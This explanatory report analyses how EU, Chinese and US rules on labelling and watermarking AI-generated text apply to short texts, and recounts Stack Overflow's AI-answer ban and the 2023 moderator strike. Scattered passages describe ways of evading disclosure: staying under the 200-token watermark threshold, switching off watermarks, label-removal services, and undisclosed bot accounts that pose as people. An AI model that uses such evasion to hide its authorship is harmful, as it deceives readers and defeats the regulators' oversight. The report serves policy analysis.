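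For most kinds of content, signatories must apply two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata attached to the file, and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text, such as a chat message, can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. If free-form text is very short, the provider doesn't have to mark it at all. But a 100-token notice that a system exports as a Word document or PDF still needs signed metadata. That metadata is lost when someone copies the words into a post. Web pages are ambiguous, because the Code's glossary lists text shown on a website as free-form and text inside an HTML file as containerised.

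The Code also normally requires signatories to give the public free access to a tool that checks for their marks. For watermarks in free-form text, they may restrict access to verified experts, because the results may be uncertain or misleading. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, civil society groups and trusted flaggers, which are organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority from platforms under EU law. The list doesn't include moderators at a shop or forum. It closely resembles the one Anthropic uses for its private preview. The restriction is meant to last only until more reliable detectors become the state of the art.

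Under the Code, providers may, but need not, add "forensic detection", which works without a watermark. The drafters judged that such detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. That judgement is sound for very short text, where results vary widely, but more debatable for long passages, where Epoch AI found that Pangram and GPTZero made very few errors on undisguised text. However, Article 50 requires a provider to make its own system's output detectable, and a general AI-writing detector doesn't show which company's model wrote a text.

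### What the guidelines exclude

The Code's section for providers has no separate rule for source code, so the European Commission dealt with it in the guidelines. They place source code outside the marking duty, along with database queries, configuration files and any comments integral to the code. They also exclude short sequences of letters, numbers or symbols, such as single words, image captions, interface labels and alt-text (the image descriptions that screen readers speak aloud for blind users). "Paris" therefore needs no mark, and "Principia Mathematica" almost certainly doesn't either.

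The Commission bases these exclusions on the purpose of Article 50, which is to protect people from deception. It reasons that the marking duty isn't aimed at content that people can't perceive or aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on. This reasoning makes sense for a button label or a message between two programs. It is less convincing for captions, since readers often rely on a caption to understand what a photograph shows. It is also imperfect for code, since a maintainer has to read the prime-number function and decide whether to accept it before a computer runs it.

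The Code exempts very short text because of the limits of current watermarks, so the exemption should shrink as watermarks improve. The Commission excluded source code for a different reason, so better technology would not bring it back under the marking duty. A court still could, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

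Article 50 therefore covers some texts that signatories don't have to watermark, those longer than a caption but shorter than 200 tokens. The kettle review and the bread answer are two examples. The Code makes logging optional too, so a signatory can leave such a text unmarked and keep no record of it. This is compatible with the Act as long as marking isn't technically feasible, and the Commission doesn't expect providers to use methods that are still experimental. But under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and providers also have to keep up with the state of the art. If reliable watermarks for 150-token texts became standard, an authority could argue that the Act required them even before the Code changed.

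### Who owes what for five outputs

The table applies these rules to five outputs. It assumes that the provider has signed the Code and that the text is free-form.

| Output | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| 40-word election post | Within the marking duty, but no watermark under the Code | A label, unless the review exception applies |
| Photo caption | None for the words | Possibly a label, if it informs the public on a public matter |
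| 12-line function | None | None |
| 300-token product description | A watermark and a way to detect it | Usually none |
| Reply from a shop's chatbot | A notice that it is an AI, and a watermark if the reply has 200 tokens or more | Usually none |

Suppose a political party uses AI to write a 40-word post about its housing plan. The party is a deployer, and it is also responsible for a volunteer who posts on its behalf. A private citizen who posts the same text on her own account does not have to label it. The European Commission excludes short texts that don't communicate any real knowledge, opinion or fact. That exclusion might cover "Vote on Sunday!" but not an argument about housing. A short post can need a label, since one of the Commission's examples is a weather service's storm warning on social media.

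To prove a breach, an authority would have to show that AI wrote the party's post. A flag from Binoculars at 50 tokens has a likelihood ratio of about 4.3, which would raise a 50% probability of AI authorship to 81%. The party's drafts, staff messages and chatbot accounts would be better evidence. The party could still rely on the review exception, since a knowledgeable employee can check 40 words in a minute without leaving a record. The Commission expects deployers to demonstrate that they complied, but an authority would struggle to disprove an employee's account of a quick review. It could more easily check whether the party had published the details of the person with editorial responsibility.

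The caption is exempt from marking, but whether it needs a label depends on a separate test. An AI-written caption that names the politicians at a private meeting states a fact on a public matter, so a newspaper that publishes it may have to label it unless an editor has checked it. An authority could learn almost nothing from a dozen words about who wrote them, so it would need the newspaper's internal records. If AI also generated the photograph, the image needs its own marks, which software may be able to read.

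No one has to mark or label the 12-line function, so there is no breach to prove. If a chatbot adds a 250-token explanation below the code, the explanation is ordinary text and probably needs a watermark. A coding assistant available only to professional developers doesn't have to tell them it is an AI, because the Commission considers that obvious. The maintainer of an open-source project still has to rely on commit trailers and the project's own disclosure rules.

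The product description is long enough to need a watermark. An authority can test for one without tracing any text on a shop's website to its source, by generating 200 descriptions with the provider's system and running them through the provider's detector. If the system adds no watermark, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate should flag about two. If the provider has reported that its detector catches 80% of such texts, it should flag about 160, and 120 flags would be seven standard deviations too low. The Code requires signatories to measure accuracy on texts of different lengths and kinds, and to give authorities access to their tools on a reasoned request.

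A low detection rate might not be a breach, however, because the Code sets no numerical minimum. Some product descriptions consist mostly of sizes, materials and model numbers. By the Gumbel-max formula, 300 tokens with 0.3 nats of entropy each are guaranteed an average score of at least 358, above the threshold of about 342 for a 1% false-positive rate. With 0.1 nats each, the guaranteed average falls to 319, below the threshold. The shop usually doesn't have to label the description, since the Commission doesn't treat product descriptions as information on matters of public interest. It could have to if the description claims that the kettle is safer for children or better for the climate.

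A chatbot must announce that it is an AI, however short its replies are. A shop that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name is the provider and owes the notice itself. An inspector can open the chat, record what appears on the screen and ask whether a person is answering, since the provider must make sure that the system discloses its nature when asked. Compliance is harder to check when a shop claims that its employees send the replies. The shop doesn't need a notice if employees properly review AI drafts and send them, but it isn't enough that an employee could step in. An authority would need the shop's message records and staff schedules to check the claim.

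The notice duty could also apply to accounts like those on r/changemyview, however short their comments are. But the Act doesn't cover systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The European Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation. A team that repeated the Zurich experiment in the EU might try to rely on that exclusion, but a marketing company that ran the same accounts could not. The research team would still have to follow research ethics rules.

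### Dates, signatories and enforcement

The transparency rules became enforceable at the start of August 2026, according to *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026). An amendment to the Act, the AI Omnibus, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. It gave no extra time for chatbot notices or labels on published text. In early December, the marking duty had therefore applied to the many chatbots released before August for only a few days, so authorities had had little time to act on missing marks.

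National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, including the largest chatbots. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

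The legal status of the guidelines changed later than some reports suggested. Faegre Drinker described the text of 20 July as final, and the law firm Reed Smith wrote that the guidelines had moved from draft to final. The wording was settled, but according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once every language version was ready. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and lists versions in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, with Romanian missing. The page gives no adoption date, but it is consistent with reports of formal adoption in November.

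Companies signed the Code quickly. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations and sign EU's AI labeling* (2026) reported nearly 200 signatories on 31 July, and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* put the number at 190. About half of the signatories are small or recently established companies. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the providers, and Getty Images, Lenovo and Lufthansa among the deployers. The Code is still open for signature.

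Signing has practical benefits. Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. For signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate and may receive more requests for information. The guidelines suggest that they compare their measures with those in the Code. In that comparison, the lack of a watermark on a 100-token text would not count as a gap, so the 200-token line may influence companies that never signed.

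Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. At present, someone with an unfamiliar text has to guess which company's detector to try. The Code allows several solutions, including a common way to query many detectors, a detection service that several providers share, and a public "signpost" in the text that shows which detector to use. Google may have a head start, since *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) mentions partnerships with other AI companies, including OpenAI and Nvidia.

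Connecting the detectors raises the overall false-positive rate. If a service runs ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a human text is 9.6%. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector's rate has to be about 0.1%, which makes short AI texts even harder to catch. A signpost to the right detector would avoid the extra tests, but if it is another hidden pattern in the words, it has to use the same limited set of free word choices as the watermark.

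### Whether the exemption makes sense

A duty to watermark every short text would often produce marks that nobody could detect. If a factual answer has only a few possible wordings, a detector can't reliably catch it unless the watermark changes what the model says. In tests on code, such changes reduced the number of working programs. Detectors could also lead to false accusations. A platform that ran one with a 1% false-positive rate on a million short human posts would flag about 10,000 of them.

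A fixed length is also easy to apply. An inspector can count a text's tokens with the provider's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Measuring the text's entropy would require the model and usually the prompt. A company planning a new product can predict roughly which outputs will need a watermark.

The 200-token line leaves out much of what people read online. La Cava and colleagues set a similar minimum of 250 tokens for their study, which excluded most Reddit comments. Most of the Zurich comments were long enough to need a watermark, but an operator who wanted to stay below the line could ask the model for 120 words.

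Length is also a poor guide to a text's entropy. The Code requires a watermark on the list of a hundred capitals, even though no detector could read it there. It exempts the original joke, in which a detector would have a good chance of finding one.

The more serious drawback is the loss of evidence about accounts. Suppose AI posts have 60 tokens each, with 0.3 nats of entropy per token. By the Gumbel-max formula, a watermarked post's average score is guaranteed to be at least 71.6, but the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is about 79.5. For ten posts together, the guaranteed minimum is 716, well above their threshold of about 658. An investigator could therefore detect the watermark across an account even if no single post revealed it, provided all the posts came from the same provider and nobody had edited them much. Without watermarks on short posts, the investigator would have to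 rely on wording and behaviour.

Marking short posts would take some providers little extra work. A watermark such as SynthID-Text acts on each token as the model generates it, before the reply's length is known. A provider that uses this method for long text will probably mark short text as well, so the exemption mainly spares it from showing that its detector works on short text. The exemption would save more work for providers that add a watermark after the model has finished writing.

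The Code could require a watermark on all free-form text where the provider's method can add one without harming quality, while still not requiring a detector to give a verdict on a single short text. Platform moderators would then need access to detectors that can test a collection of posts together. Someone running an open-weight model could still switch the watermark off. Article 50 also applies to providers of open-source systems, but it doesn't require a private person who does this to label the 40-word posts they publish.

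## Labelling and bot laws in China and the United States

Since 1 September 2025, China has required labels on AI-generated text of any length, with no equivalent of the EU's 200-token threshold. However, the most important label for a short text is a visible one, which the user can delete. In the United States, the main rules affecting short text don't require labels. California regulates automated accounts, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, acts against deceptive reviews and advertising. Authorities in the two countries therefore have to prove different facts, some of which are much easier to prove than who wrote a nine-word comment.

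### Visible and hidden labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and three other government bodies jointly issued China's labelling rules in March 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) gives an English translation. The rules require two kinds of label, explicit and implicit.

Explicit labels are visible to readers. A provider can put one at the beginning, middle or end of a text, or display a notice beside the text or elsewhere on the screen. The measures came with a mandatory technical standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. Under the standard, a label in words must include both AI and generation or synthesis, as "AI-generated" does. A superscript "AI" is also enough. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's technology bureau, compares the superscript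 to the "TM" on a trademark in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The aim was to inform readers without interrupting them.

Only services that could confuse or mislead the public must show visible labels, but the standard's examples include chatbots and writing tools that imitate people. If a service lets users download, copy or export its output, those files need visible labels too. Caixin Global (2025) reports that text copied from Qingyan, a chatbot by the Chinese company Zhipu, includes a disclaimer. Someone who pastes a one-line answer from Qingyan into a forum has to delete the disclaimer or post it with the answer. Users are therefore less likely to leave out the disclosure by accident, but if they delete it, the remaining words show no trace of the deletion.

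Users can also ask a provider for output without a visible label. The provider may agree if its service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must then keep "the relevant logs" for at least six months. These logs could be valuable evidence about a short text, but the measures don't specify whether they must contain the text itself. They might show only that a certain user asked for unlabelled output.

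Implicit labels are hidden in a file's metadata. The standard requires a field named "AIGC", which records whether the content is (1), may be (2) or is suspected to be (3) AI-generated. The field also identifies the provider and gives the item a unique number, which could help an investigator trace a file to its source. According to Zilan Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study from the Oxford China Policy Lab, every AI-generated file needs this hidden label, even if the user has asked for output without a visible one.

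None of this helps with a comment that someone types or pastes into a website, because the comment isn't a file. China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted a guide to hidden labels for text in August 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text Content* shows that it concerns the metadata of text files. Copying the words out of a file doesn't copy the metadata.

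A watermark in the wording could survive copying, but China only encourages providers to add one. Yu calls watermarking robust but says it demands more technical skill than many small and medium-sized platforms have. Making the watermark optional loses little for a single short comment, since a detector could seldom read it there. But it also gives up the evidence that a detector could combine across hundreds of short comments from one account, as the EU's exemption does.

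### A short comment with no metadata

Suppose someone posts this comment about a restaurant on a Chinese platform, shown here in English:

> Worth the queue. The broth is rich, the noodles are fresh, and the staff were lovely. I'll be back.

The measures set out three checks for the platform. It first looks for a hidden label in the file's metadata. If the label identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must tell readers. The restaurant comment has no file or metadata, so this check finds nothing.

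The platform then checks whether the user has declared the comment AI-generated. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post, and platforms must give them a way to do so. If the user has declared it, the platform adds a notice that the comment *may* be AI-generated.

If the user declares nothing, the third check depends on whether the platform notices a visible label in the text, such as a chatbot's disclaimer that the user forgot to delete, or "other traces" of AI generation. If it does, it must warn readers that it suspects the comment is AI-generated. Otherwise, the comment appears without a label.

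An ordinary text comment can therefore be labelled as possible or suspected AI output, but not as confirmed, even if its author admits to using a chatbot. The categories are based on where the evidence came from, not on how likely it is that AI wrote the comment.

Sources disagree about whether platforms have to look for traces of AI generation. Qian writes that they must actively detect AI content. Yu writes that detection isn't mandatory, because many platforms lack the ability, and that the system relies instead on user declarations and whatever traces platforms identify. The wording of the measures fits Yu's reading better, since it sets out what a platform must do after detecting something. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) reports that the standards committee also published a detection framework, but Qian describes the official guidance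 on detection as non-binding and vague. China doesn't require detection to meet any particular level of accuracy.

The value of a "suspected" label depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. If a platform ran Binoculars on a million 50-token comments, 100,000 of them written by AI, it would label about 21,600 AI comments and 45,000 human ones at the rates Janga and Zhan measured. Only about a third of the labels would be correct, and the other 78,400 AI comments would have no label. A reader who saw an unlabelled comment should therefore lower the probability of AI authorship only from 10% to 8.4%.

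A classifier trained on the platform's own posts could do much better, but the restaurant comment is only about half as long as those in the example. Chinese may also be hard for detectors, since it had by far the worst results of the 17 languages in Trokhymovych and colleagues' test.

To penalise the commenter for not declaring AI use, an authority would have to show that AI wrote the comment. The best evidence would be the commenter's chat history or a provider's log. If the commenter used a foreign chatbot, there may never have been a Chinese label or log.

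### Enforcement in China

Checking whether a service adds labels is much easier than finding out who wrote a comment. An inspector can ask a chatbot a question and see whether a notice appears. To check a platform, the inspector can upload a file with a hidden label, or declare a test comment to be AI-generated, and see what the platform shows readers.

The CAC has acted on inspections of this kind. In April 2026 it announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor CapCut, the image and video generator Dreamina, and Catbox, an app for creating virtual characters and stories (Jiang, 2026, *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*). Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.

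Two days later, the CAC launched a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The table combines the results of the campaign's two stages with those of an earlier action against unlabelled content. The figures come from TechNode (2026), iFeng's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026) and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

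| Announced | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, websites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | over 543,000 | 13,421 | – |
| July 2026, first stage | over 6 million | over 26,000 | over 14,000 |
| September 2026, second stage | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 | over 2,400 |

These totals reflect how active the authorities have been, but not how many people or companies comply with the labelling rules. The first stage targeted unregistered models and the poisoning of training data as well as poor labelling. The second stage concentrated on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. None of the totals separates text from images and video. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported in late October that enforcement had intensified, partly because of the labelling requirements.

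Yu's article gives figures on compliance. In the first four months, the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items of text, images, audio and video, and gave users more than 1 billion labelled files. If the two counts are comparable, users received fewer than 1% of the labelled items as labelled files. The rest probably had only an on-screen notice, which is lost when a user copies or retypes the words. Social media and video platforms added notices to more than 220 million items.

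A month after the rules took effect, the standards committee's secretariat ran a survey in which 76.4% of respondents said they had noticed more labels and 60% said the labels were useful warnings. But the survey measured people's impressions, and respondents could not know how much AI content was unlabelled.

After the system had been running for almost ten months, Qian found errors in both directions. Many AI videos still had no label, while users of Weibo and Rednote (Xiaohongshu) complained that platforms had wrongly flagged posts they had written themselves using popular templates. Templates make wording more predictable, so these complaints fit what is known about detectors, but they don't measure how common the errors are. Digital artists had similar trouble, and some livestreamed themselves at work to prove that they weren't using AI.

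Qian argues that regulators don't expect perfect compliance and instead use repeated campaigns to keep violations within a tolerable range. That is a plausible reading of the record, though the CAC has not published such a range.

For short comments, platforms have achieved more by acting against accounts than against individual posts. From January to April 2026, Rednote reported acting against more than 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake AI-generated posts. Rednote has a commercial reason to go beyond the law, because its business depends on users believing they are talking to other people. It is unclear how many of the accounts it acted against belonged to humans.

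The CAC's campaign has also targeted automated accounts. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists, among other cases, accounts that promoted "hosting" software, which uses AI to run accounts and exchange comments as if it were a real person. The notice cites large amounts of low-quality, near-identical text as a problem. Such repetition is visible across many comments even when each is only a few words long.

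Courts can consider a missing label as part of a wider case. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had posted AI-generated videos making false claims about a dead livestreaming host. The court noted that the user had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources, and ordered an apology and compensation. But the host's agency had sued over its reputation, so the central question was whether the claims were false and damaging. The same claims in a one-line comment could have harmed the agency whether a person or an AI wrote them.

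### California's bot law

California's bot law, SB 1001, has applied since July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. It defines a bot as an automated online account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. The law prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. It applies only when the user is trying to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. Users who clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot are not liable.

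The law doesn't require proof that AI wrote anything. A program that posts the same human-written slogan a thousand times can be a bot, but a person who copies a chatbot's replies and posts them by hand probably isn't running one. An account that answers strangers within two seconds, day and night for a week, is almost certainly automated, even if it only posts "Great price!" An investigator could confirm the automation with login records, the account's software or payments for the server it runs on.

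The other elements are harder to prove. If an undisclosed bot truthfully tells shoppers that a kettle boils a litre of water in two minutes, the seller could argue that the bot deceived nobody about the content of its message, even if shoppers thought they were talking to a person. The seller's instructions to the bot could show what it was meant to achieve, but an authority would need to obtain them. The EU's Article 50 requires chatbots to identify themselves, and an authority does not have to prove an intent to deceive.

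California's law might not cover the Zurich accounts on r/changemyview. They were used to study persuasion, not to sell anything, and they weren't clearly meant to influence an election. A researcher also checked every comment, so the university could have argued that the posts were partly a person's work. A company that used the same software to recommend its own products would find both arguments harder to make, especially if nobody reviewed the posts.

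The law does not require online platforms to search for bots, even if their moderators have timing data and login records that would prove automation.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024, is closer to the labelling laws in China and the EU, but its marking duties don't cover text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date from January to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's Article 50 took effect.

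The California Act applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems create, offer users a visible label for such content, and provide a free tool to check whether it came from their system. The Act's definition of generative AI includes systems that write text, but these duties don't cover text. Adobe's *Generative AI content labeling FAQ* groups the Act with the EU AI Act as laws that require durable, machine-readable metadata on "qualifying content", which under the California law excludes a chatbot's written answers.

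If a shop asks an AI to make a picture with the words "Best kettle ever", the provider has to put a hidden disclosure in the image, but it doesn't have to mark the same words generated as text. An authority can check compliance by generating an image and examining the file, without investigating who wrote any particular post.

From January 2027, AB 853 will require large online platforms to check for provenance data, which records where a file came from, and to let users see it. This should make pictures and recordings easier to trace, but it won't help with a text comment that never had such data.

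### The FTC's rule on fake reviews

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. It bars businesses from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer has used the product, or what the reviewer's experience was. It also bars them from buying reviews that they knew or should have known were fake in one of these ways. Businesses that knowingly break the rule can face civil penalties.

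The kettle review described earlier begins, "I bought this kettle three months ago and use it every day." If a chatbot wrote that sentence for a real customer who had done both, the review's claims would be true. If an employee of the manufacturer invented the customer and typed the review by hand, it would be fake. If the FTC used a perfect AI detector to identify fake reviews, the detector would be wrong in both cases.

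The shop's records are more useful. Suppose that 90% of genuine reviewers have a matching order in the shop's system, but only 5% of fake reviewers do. A missing order is then 9.5 times as likely for a fake reviewer as for a genuine one (95% against 10%), and would raise a 10% suspicion that the review is fake to 51%. These rates are invented, and an honest reviewer might have received the kettle as a gift or bought it elsewhere. But the check works equally well on reviews of any length.

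AI use can still be evidence of deception. If a seller asked a chatbot for fifty five-star reviews from imaginary customers, the prompt would be close to proof that the reviewers don't exist. It would be much better evidence than the wording of the reviews, but an investigator could see it only by obtaining the seller's chat history or the provider's log.

The rule is aimed at businesses, so it doesn't cover a member of the public who posts a false review to annoy a restaurant, and it doesn't make a website liable merely for hosting other people's reviews. The moderator at the shop can use order records to decide which reviews to investigate, but the rule doesn't require the moderator to work out which ones AI wrote.

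### The Workado order

The FTC has also acted against exaggerated claims for AI detectors. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC said the detector's model had been trained to classify academic writing, although Workado marketed it for a wider range of text.

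The difference between the advertised and tested accuracy is even larger as likelihood ratios. If a detector is equally accurate on human and AI texts, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 98/2 = 49 at the advertised accuracy, but 53/47 = 1.13 at the tested one. A moderator who initially saw a 10% chance that a text was AI-written would raise it to 84% after a flag if they believed the advertised accuracy, but the tested accuracy would only justify 11%.

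The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence and notify customers about the settlement. To enforce such an order, the FTC can test a detector on texts whose authors it already knows, so it doesn't have to work out who wrote a disputed text.

The order applies only to Workado and doesn't set a minimum accuracy for detectors. A company could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy on long essays while its product did little better than chance on restaurant comments.

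### One short review under each law

A nine-word review might read, "Boils fast and looks great. Best kettle I've owned." The table shows how the laws would treat it in four situations, assuming it appears in China for the first column and in California for the other two.

| Who produced the review | China's labelling measures | California's bot law | FTC review rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer wrote it | No duty | No breach | No breach |
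| A chatbot wrote it for a customer, who agrees with it and posts it | Customer must declare AI use | No breach | No breach |
| The seller's employee wrote it, posing as a customer | No duty | No breach | Breach |
| The seller's undisclosed bot generated and posted it | Seller must declare AI use | Probable breach | Breach |

China's duty depends on the origin of the text, so an authority must establish whether AI wrote nine ordinary words to prove a breach by the customer in the second row. A duty tied to the account, like California's, is easier to enforce when the account has a long history. It is of little use against a new account with a single post, unless the investigator can get records from the seller or the platform.

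China also prohibits people from maliciously removing labels and from supplying tools to do so. Qian found paid removal services on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, and free ones on GitHub, mostly for images and video. Selling such a service can be easier to prove than AI authorship, because the seller has to advertise to find customers. Proving that a commenter deleted "AI-generated" from a pasted sentence would still require a record of the original.

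A rule against deception, like the FTC's, depends on whether the reviewer exists and has used the kettle. Of the three rules, only this one applies to the employee in the third row, and order records or staff messages could prove the breach without any analysis of the wording. But only China's measures require readers to be told that a chatbot wrote the honest customer's review in the second row, and in practice they depend on the customer to disclose it.

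## Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers

Disclosure laws leave most decisions about short posts to the platforms that host them. Answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are often a few sentences with a few lines of code. Within days of ChatGPT's release, the site had to start making such decisions. By June 2023, six months after it banned AI answers, many of its moderators were on strike over what evidence they could use to enforce the ban.

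Stack Overflow is part of Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites run by one company. Members elect volunteer moderators, who can delete posts and suspend accounts.

### Why the moderators banned AI answers

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022) announced the ban. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), a later version of that announcement, explains that the moderators who happened to be on the site that weekend imposed it after consulting the company. They called it temporary because they didn't think they had the right to make a permanent rule.

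The moderators' main concern was that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked plausible and took almost no effort to produce. Users posted thousands of them, and often only an expert reading carefully could find the mistake. To keep up, the moderators decided to act against users instead of individual posts. They could suspend anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the post was otherwise acceptable, and the company let them impose a 30-day suspension for a first offence.

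The ban required moderators to establish whether AI wrote an answer, which is harder than establishing whether the answer is wrong. An expert can often show that code is wrong by running it, but this doesn't reveal who wrote it.

*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with Reddit and found that Stack Overflow users wrote their answers differently after the ban. But ChatGPT was released the same week the ban began, so their effects are hard to separate.

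### How moderators judged an answer

Moderators kept many of their methods secret, but some users described their own in the comments in *Timeline for GPT on the platform* (2023). One wrote that a search usually began with something odd in a post and ended with confirmation from the poster's history. Another pointed out that moderators also considered earlier posts and writing style, except in the most obvious cases.

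Checking an account's other answers, especially its older ones, is sensible, but experience alone doesn't make a judge accurate. One commenter had saved 2,000 answers they attributed to ChatGPT and felt confident they could recognise its style. Without knowing who had written those answers, the commenter couldn't learn from any mistakes.

### The company's instruction of May 2023

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop suspending users for posting AI content. It published a shorter and milder version the next day. Stack Exchange (2023) released the full text in July.

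The company had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors misclassified 32% of the posts as AI-written, with a margin of error of 6 points. The rate fell to about 12% when two detectors had to agree and rose to about 50% when a flag from either one was enough.

The instruction then treated a 50% false-positive rate as meaning that half of the flagged posts could be human, but that share also depends on how common AI-written posts are. If AI wrote 2.5% of posts and the detectors caught all of them, 95% of the flagged posts would be human. The company's case against scanning every post was therefore stronger than it realised. If a moderator already saw an even chance that a post was AI-written, a flag from this pair of detectors could raise the probability to at most 67%.

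The company also found large differences between countries. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as their share of activity would predict, users in India 1.75 times as many, and users in the United States 0.6 times as many. The company blamed detectors that mistake the English of non-native speakers for AI writing. One commenter replied that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more, and people writing in a second language do have more reason to ask it for help. The company could have separated the two explanations by running the detectors on each country's posts from before ChatGPT, where any gap between countries would have to be bias.

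Under the instruction, moderators could act on AI use only if the author freely admitted it, and they weren't allowed to ask. Pasted chatbot phrases, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Suspicious timing was only a reason to check the quality of a user's answers. Moderators could still suspend someone for repeatedly posting poor answers, as long as they gave quality as the reason.

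### Were most of the suspensions wrong?

In early June, the company's vice-president for community management, who posted under the single name Philippe, presented more of the company's evidence in *GPT on the platform*. The argument was based on a comparison of two numbers.

The first was the suspension rate, the share of users posting at least three answers in a week who were suspended within three weeks. It rose from about 0.4% before the ban to 6.6% afterwards. If each of these suspended users had posted exactly three AI answers, the site would have been receiving at least 330 AI answers a week.

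The second was an estimate of how many AI answers people were posting. Stack Exchange's software saves a draft when a user stops typing for several seconds, so pasted answers tend to leave fewer drafts than typed ones. Many people paste answers from their own notes, so the number of drafts can't show whether a particular answer came from an AI. But the company used changes in the ratio of answers with many drafts to answers with few to roughly estimate the total for the whole site. Its estimate was about 700 AI answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of all answers, and 70 to 100 a week by June.

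At three answers per user, 330 answers correspond to 110 suspended users, and 70 to 100 answers correspond to 23 to 33 users. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that 70% to 79% of the suspensions were wrong.

However, a single AI answer was enough for a suspension. If each of the 110 users had posted one AI answer and written the other two themselves, every suspension could have been correct, and the total would have been only 110 AI answers a week, close to the company's estimate. The drafts would also miss users who pasted an AI answer and then spent time editing it on the site. Philippe accepted that a change in behaviour might have hidden some AI use but saw little evidence of such a change. The figures are a good reason to suspect that many suspensions were wrong, but they don't establish how many.

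Philippe also linked the suspensions to a 42% fall in the number of people posting three or more answers a week. ChatGPT may have contributed to that fall by reducing the number of easy questions posted to the site. Philippe replied that the site still received about 18 questions for every frequent answerer, but this doesn't show how many of those questions the frequent answerers could or wanted to answer.

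### The strike

The strike began on 5 June 2023. By 9 June, more than 1,100 people had signed its open letter, including over 100 of the network's 538 elected moderators, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). A striking moderator told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more because of the strike.

The strikers argued that the instruction would let false answers and plagiarism spread, and that it overrode rules the communities had chosen for themselves. They also objected that the company had told moderators one thing in private and the public another. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), a study based on 2,070 messages and interviews with 14 community members, found that the company had been losing the community's trust for years by making decisions without it, and that the AI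 instruction turned the resulting resentment into a strike.

Some moderators said they didn't rely on detectors, so the detectors' error rates were weak evidence of how often the moderators themselves were wrong. They also pointed out that the company hadn't identified a single suspension it knew to be wrong. Philippe replied that the company couldn't, because it had no reliable way to tell which posts were AI-written. Without one, moderators couldn't show that their suspensions were right either.

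A blind test could have measured the moderators' accuracy. Commenters proposed mixing answers from before ChatGPT with newly generated ones and asking moderators to sort them. Their refinements included hiding the number of AI answers, adding human answers that detectors had wrongly flagged, and presenting about three answers from each user at a time. The company had said it would consider a method with a false-positive rate below one in 50. Moderators would have had to judge about 150 human-written cases without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they met this standard.

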